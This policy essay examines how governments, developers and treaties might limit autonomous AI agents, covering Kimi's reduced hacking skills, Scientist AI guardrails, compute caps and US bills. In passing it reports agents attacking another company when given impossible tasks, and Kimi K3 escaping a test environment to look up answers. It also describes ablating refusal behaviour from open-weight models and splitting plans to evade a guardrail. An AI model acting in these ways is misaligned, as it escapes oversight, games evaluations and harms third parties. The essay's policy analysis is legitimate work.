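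Microsoft's requirement to fail addresses the problem in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, where many agents had impossible tasks and hundreds attacked another company. An agent that followed the rule would have reported that it could not do the task. It is not yet clear whether training can make a model follow the rule when breaking it would let the model succeed. Laboratories train their models to complete difficult tasks, and a model rewarded for persistence may learn to look for a way around every obstacle. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from the closed environment of a test to look for the answers online.

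A limit is more dependable if it works whatever the model does. Anthropic already requires such limits when a customer connects Claude to equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output.

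Anthropic has no matching requirement for an agent that only handles money or computer accounts, though most of the idea would still apply. Limits on the advertising agent would not be difficult to arrange. The bank could decline payments above £5,000, the provider's computers could stop processing the agent's requests after 31 March, and the agent's program could sit in a folder that the agent can read but not change.

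Providers and governments encourage such arrangements but mostly leave them to the customer. Microsoft requires users of its business AI services to put technical controls on applications that act autonomously. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to give an agent as few privileges as possible and to decide, before connecting it to real data, who can stop it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

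These measures work well for an owner who wants them. A customer who doesn't want them can raise the limit at the bank, renew the agent automatically every month, or delete the end date from the program. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can still enforce the end date. The customer can then connect the same scaffold to a different model, which is usually a small change. Since downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, the customer can keep the agent with some loss of ability.

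### Models that anyone can download

Nobody needs permission to run an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. It also cannot recall the copies. A licence can impose conditions, but those for Kimi K3 mainly concern businesses. A company that sells access to the model may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must display Moonshot's branding. TechInformed notes that these conditions do not apply to internal use.

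Training a model to refuse gives little protection once people can alter it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found a particular pattern in a model's internal activity when it refused a request. After they removed that pattern, the models mostly complied with harmful requests, and their other abilities barely changed. People now publish versions of popular models with the refusals removed.

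The developer's best opportunity to set limits therefore comes before release, when it decides what the model learns. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

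Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. For each flaw, each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained without the removal succeeded within three attempts on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model on 81.0 per cent.

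Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this effect was small beside the model's overall progress. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3 per cent on the same test. Without the removal, further training would have added 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 per cent in Moonshot's test, so an attacker could download a slightly stronger model anyway. Anyone with enough computing power could also train the missing skill back into Kimi, although this would be expensive for a model with nearly three trillion parameters.

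AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as saying it made the removal because it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may well have met that standard, since it says the model remains behind the best closed ones. But the standard is rather weak, because it allows the hacking ability of downloadable models to rise as quickly as that of closed ones, as long as they stay behind. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison, with and without the removal, which would show whether Moonshot's result is typical.

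Removing a model's ability to build agents would be much harder than removing its ability to hack. Developers can at least identify the exercises and specialised material used for hacking, and even so most of the skill remained. Writing a scaffold takes only ordinary programming, so a model that could not do it would be a poor programmer.

A developer might instead leave out the training that makes a model good at *being* an agent, such as practice in using tools and persisting with long tasks. The PostTrainBench results on software tools suggest that other people could restore much of this ability. Developers also have little reason to leave the training out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the model's improvement on long programming jobs, from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent on the company's own test, and a project in which the model worked through 167 missions to teach a simulated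 human body to walk.

### An AI system with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, wants developers to build powerful AI without agency. He and his colleagues describe such a design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). He founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop it.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain what people have observed and assigns each a probability. The second part answers questions by working out what those theories imply, weighted by how likely each theory is. If two theories of a disease are about equally likely and predict very different effects for a drug, the answer should reflect that uncertainty instead of relying on one theory.

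Bengio and his colleagues also want to change how Scientist AI learns from text. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, so it can pick up their aims and deceptions. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence to explain. If a salesman writes that a drug is safe, the system learns that he wrote this, and treats the drug's safety as one possible reason and his commission as another.

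In Drexler's terms, this is a service that answers questions. It would reduce the risk that a provider accidentally trains an agent while trying to make a useful model. But a customer could put it in the same loop as any other model. The customer would repeatedly ask it which available action is most likely to make money and have a second program carry out the answer. The better the system understands the world, the more capable this agent would be, much as Larks argues about planning tools.

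Bengio and his colleagues expect that people may create agents despite the risks, and they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail around them. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Since Scientist AI has no goals, it should have no reason to help the agent get an action approved.

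A guardrail that blocks actions above a set risk of disaster needs a very low limit if the agent takes many actions. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If an agent takes 10,000 actions just under that limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Most real actions would be much safer than that, but an agent might split a dangerous plan into steps that each look acceptable, so the guardrail would have to assess the whole plan.

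The guardrail also has to stay in place. A provider that keeps Scientist AI on its own computers can run every answer through the guardrail before the customer receives it. If the provider publishes the weights or somebody steals them, an owner who wants the money-making agent can run the question-answering part without the guardrail.

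## Laws and agreements that would limit the building of agents

A provider's rules bind only its own customers, so someone who wants a money-making agent can try another provider or download a model. A law can bind everyone in a country, and a treaty could in principle bind most of the world. But one builder may be enough to cause the harm, so a law could fail even if nearly everyone obeys it.

### How complete compliance must be

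Suppose *n* people or organisations could each build a dangerous agent, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one builds the agent is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1,000 such actors and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one builds the agent in a given year is about 63 per cent, even though an average of 999 refrain.

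| Actors able to build the agent | Chance that at least one does in a year, if *p* is 0.1 per cent | *p* needed to hold that chance to 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 1 in 195 |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 1 in 19,500 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 per cent | 1 in 195,000 |

If there are ten times as many actors, *p* must be ten times lower to keep the overall risk the same. Even a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds the first agent adds up to about 40 per cent over a decade. But lowering a steady yearly chance from 63 per cent to 5 per cent would lengthen the average wait for the first agent from 1.6 years to 20. In the earlier arithmetic, this wait is the part of *W* spent waiting for a client.

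Assuming independence ignores events that affect every actor at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and in the tenth a war or a new model raises every actor's *p* to 1 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of an agent in a year picked at random falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, and nearly all the danger falls in the bad year. Actors also differ. If ten of the 1,000 each have a *p* of 10 per cent and the rest would never do it, the yearly chance is 65 per cent, much as before. A government could manage to watch those ten, but if it couldn't identify them it would have to watch all 1,000.

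People who mean well can still build a harmful agent. "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers a group of well-meaning people who can each take an action alone if they judge that it would do good. If they all follow their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Suppose that an agent would do more harm than good, and that each of five laboratories has an independent 16 per cent chance of misjudging this. The chance that at least one builds it is 58 per cent. If building it required a majority vote of the five, the chance would be 3 per cent. "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that people in this position hold back or defer to the group, and a law can require this of those who would not do it by choice.

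"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) considers an extreme case of the problem. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. A few people out of billions would use it, and no present government could reliably stop them in advance. His possible remedies are to hold back the technology, change the range of human motives, police people well enough to stop such plans early, and establish effective global governance.

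An assembled agent resembles this home-made bomb in that its parts, a short program and a model anyone can download, are easy to get. But no agent of 2026 has come close to destroying a city, and other people's AI can help stop a hostile agent, whereas a second bomb gives no protection from the first. So agents would be a black ball only if models became far more dangerous and defence failed to keep up. Drexler and his critics disagree about whether that will happen.

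The number of actors depends on how they get the agent. If 20 organisations can train a new leading model, *p* must be below about 1 in 390 for each to keep the yearly chance under 5 per cent. If a million people can assemble an agent from existing models, *p* must be below 1 in 19.5 million for each. Training is also easier for governments to detect because it requires large buildings full of chips, while assembling an agent requires only a laptop and an account with a provider.

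### Banning the combination and keeping the tools

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prohibit only AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls the AI that would stay legal "Tool AI". This includes highly intelligent but narrow systems, and general ones that need constant supervision. Such AI is close to the services Drexler describes, and Aguirre likewise expects it to transform medicine and science.

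Under his plan, developers would report how much computing they use, and hard caps would limit how much goes into training a system and how fast the finished system runs. Because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, governments could have them build the caps into the hardware, much as phone makers build in security features. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour. The most capable systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

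These measures would do a lot to stop a company from training a new and more powerful agent. The cap on running speed could also prevent anyone from running an enormous number of copies in one data centre. The plan would do much less to stop customers from assembling agents out of legal tools, because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. A general, highly intelligent model that waits for instructions is a legal tool, and a customer can make it autonomous in an afternoon by running it in a loop. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems that keep human oversight, but the customer decides whether to keep it.

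Regulators could close the gap by classifying a model by what it can do inside an ordinary scaffold. Many leading general models might then count as autonomous, and the tools that remained legal would be narrower or would run only on a provider's supervised computers. The public would lose a good deal more under this plan than first appears.

Liability works best against a company with money to lose. The anonymous owner of ChaosGPT probably had little money, and a victim would first have had to identify them. A court would also have to decide who "developed" an agent if one company trained the model, a volunteer wrote the scaffold and the owner typed in the goal. If the company that trained the model had to pay, it would have a strong reason to vet its customers and to stop publishing weights.

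### A cap on computing power and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the working limits are far lower.

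The draft prohibits training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Further training of an existing model may use up to 10²³. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility. Chips in different places count together if they are networked to do one job.

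The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so training on them would take the following times.

| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 15 days |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of an existing model | 5 months |
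| 10²⁴ | Limit on training a new model | 4 years |

Four years gives inspectors a good chance of discovering an illegal new model. Five months is much less reassuring, and many useful changes to an existing model take far less time than that. One attempt in PostTrainBench runs for ten hours on a single H100 and uses at most 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 1/280 of the level at which monitoring would begin, though the benchmark uses very small models.

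Limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and people could then train a model with that ability without approval. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump in efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have saved about two years of ordinary progress.

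For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general models more capable. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to know most of them by name. Countries that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects. The draft covers the whole world because narrower pauses would not last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if both countries stopped, someone else might catch up within a couple of years.

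Anyone could still build an agent by running an existing open-weight model in a loop. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and nobody could legally train another model of that size. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. A scaffold doesn't change them either, so a better scaffold would apparently be legal unless the coalition widened the rule.

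The chip limit would catch some of these agents by accident, because it also covers memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with three trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 1,500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so its owner would need a monitored facility. At three bits it would take up about 1,125 gigabytes and fit on unmonitored chips, with some loss of quality. Smaller models fit easily. Even in a monitored facility, inspectors would first check whether the chips were training a model or running one, and an agent's use of the chips can look much like a chatbot's.

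Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which "would require more invasive measures". They want to stop before anyone trains such a system. In the year since, developers have trained much stronger models. Several of these are free to download, and a cap on training cannot take back the copies people already have.

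### The bills in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released early that month, includes systems that people could "easily" modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Wording like this would matter for assembled agents, because it would make a model illegal if adding a scaffold were enough to give it the forbidden ability.

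The bill they introduced on 23 September defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

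The bill also lists six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside their own company.

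The first trait is almost a definition of a development service, so this bill would ban the services themselves. Aguirre would ban the dangerous systems but keep many of the tools that could build them. If governments could enforce a ban on development services everywhere, the first premise of the objection to Drexler's model would no longer hold, because nobody could order an agent from a comprehensive development service. Drexler's plan would also suffer, since it relies on the same services to design the defences.

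It is unclear which systems already have the trait. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill outlaws products now in use. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI already plays a major part in building AI, and that some experts expect full automation within a few years. But the models that Epoch AI tested could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. A court would have to decide whether "automate" means doing some of the work or all of it, so developers could risk prison without knowing beforehand whether the bill covers their systems.

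The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Reason also objects to. But carelessness is a large part of the danger. Many people installed OpenClaw without isolating it from their private files, and a law that covered only people who intend harm would not apply to an owner who ignored an obvious risk.

Because the bill covers possession, it would apply to assembled agents, unlike MIRI's limits on training. Someone in Texas who downloads a model with a precursor trait would break the law even without training anything. The ban would be hard to enforce, because the police can't tell from outside which files are on a home computer, and searching enough computers to make a difference would be extraordinarily intrusive. In practice, it would mostly restrain American companies and make downloadable models harder to find. Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish their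 models from China, and people outside the United States could still use them.

Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He said in an interview released on 11 November that it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which according to Reason uses the term only once and doesn't define it. A ban would slow the laboratories, which now use AI for much of their research. In the earlier arithmetic, it would delay *S* and perhaps *D*, because strong services and directly built agents would both arrive later. It would have little effect on *W*, because a service that connects a planner to an executor for a customer isn't improving itself, and the agent it delivers need not improve itself either.

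Some employees of AI companies support the larger bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, opposes the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause of some years may be necessary, but considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive. The sponsors want other countries to join and would make international agreements and export controls American policy, but until others joined, only American developers would have stopped.

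### Making society harder to harm instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this whole approach in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology even after it works well. Like Toner, they think that keeping capable AI in a few trusted hands would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall. They also think this would concentrate power in the companies that kept their licences, and that if everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could cause trouble everywhere at once.

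They prefer resilience, which means making harm less likely to spread and easier to recover from. They would put more effort into email filters, secure browsers and similar protections near the point of attack, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a thief. They also favour better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and open competition between many developers.

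The formula for compliance has room for this view. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous agent, once built, causes a disaster despite the defences. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then

1 − (1 − *ph*)ⁿ

so a given percentage cut in *h* is worth exactly as much as the same cut in *p*. With 1,000 actors, the figures are as follows.

| | Defences always fail | Defences stop nine agents in ten |
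|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 per cent | 63 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| *p* = 0.01 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 1 per cent |

Better defences also have the practical advantage of working against builders whom no government has identified. Events in 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. The British cyber agency thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight model that a strict ban might have made unavailable. Adoption has also been uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, with agents far more common inside OpenAI than among its customers.

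Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker where defence is much harder than attack. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and add that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defenders eventually win. An email filter that misses one message in ten is still useful, but missing one engineered pandemic in ten could be a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on AI's effects arriving gradually, which is less certain for an agent that needs no company to adopt it. OpenClaw was running on many private computers within months of its release.

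Restriction and resilience can work together if a law targets dangerous abilities that defenders have little use for, but they conflict when the same model is useful to both attackers and defenders. A ban on the strongest hacking models might lower *p* by keeping them from criminals, but raise *h* because hospitals and software companies could no longer use them to find security flaws in their own systems.

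### The danger of watching everyone

To stop a million people from assembling agents at home, a government would have to know what programs they run. Police with that access would also be able to see what people read, whom they write to and which opposition party they help. An elected government might build the system for good reasons and leave it to a successor who uses it to stay in power. Since no human staff could watch a million computers, AI would do most of the monitoring, with access to nearly everything. That AI would be extremely dangerous if it were stolen or if the government lost control of it.

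Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors for signs of preparation for mass destruction. He recognises that such a system could make tyranny permanent, and that building one would create a risk even if it were kept switched off. He thinks the system could still be preferable if the alternative were the near-certain destruction of civilisation. The evidence on today's agents doesn't come near to meeting that condition.

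Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing carries the greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. By comparison, counting chips and inspecting data centres is like inspecting nuclear plants, and governments could limit the risk of abuse with narrow legal powers, shared international control and public reporting. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close has less reason to accept that doing nothing is riskier, but the safeguards are sensible either way.

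Their better answer, to my mind the one on which the proposal stands or falls, concerns timing.

While training still needs large data centres, governments can limit it without monitoring private computers. Once a home computer can train or run a dangerous model, the only option left would be surveillance of private computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt could work and say would certainly be morally undesirable. This is a good argument for limiting training early, but it doesn't help with models that people have already downloaded. A free society would have to rely mostly on defence against those.

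### Where the law stands, and how to test a limit

By December 2026, Congress had passed neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor any narrower ban on self-improving AI. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

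Other American bills are less sweeping. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who skipped the tests. Congress Docket gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the testers would have to look for systems that can operate alone for long periods and change themselves to escape human control, which comes closer to describing a unified agent than most proposals do. The Senate has not debated the bill. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would slow training, but an assembled agent can run in existing data centres.

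The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the largest general models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws apply mainly to companies that train models. Somebody who assembles an agent at home faces more legal risk from ordinary laws against fraud and hacking, which usually apply only after the agent has acted.

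Governments could prepare for stricter limits without adopting them yet. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND in which the United States would invest in ways to see who has computing power and to verify possible agreements, and would write emergency plans in advance.

If a government adopted a limit, a few years without a known violation would be poor evidence that it worked. People would need to see 58 years without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one was no higher than 5 per cent. Violations may also go unnoticed. Inspectors would need tests that show sooner whether the limit is working.

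Governments could estimate how many chip clusters are hidden by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team traces sales records and finds 80 large clusters, while another studies electricity use and finds 50, of which 40 are also on the first list. The first team found 40 of the second team's 50 clusters, which suggests that it found about 80 per cent of all clusters, so there are probably about 100 in total. The two teams together have found 90, so about ten are still hidden. The estimate would be too low if some owners had hidden from both methods, for example by buying smuggled chips and generating their own power.

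For assembled agents, a government could hire small teams to break the rule under supervision. Each team would get a modest budget and try to run a forbidden kind of agent for a month, with a harmless goal and on a sealed network. Investigators who did not know the teams' identities would try to find the agent in time. In the example with 1,000 actors and a *p* of 0.1 per cent, investigators would have to stop about 95 per cent of agents to bring the yearly chance of a disaster down to 5 per cent. Catching all of 60 test teams would be good evidence that they could. With a million actors and the same *p*, they would have to stop 99.995 per cent, and the government would need about 60,000 teams to show that they could.
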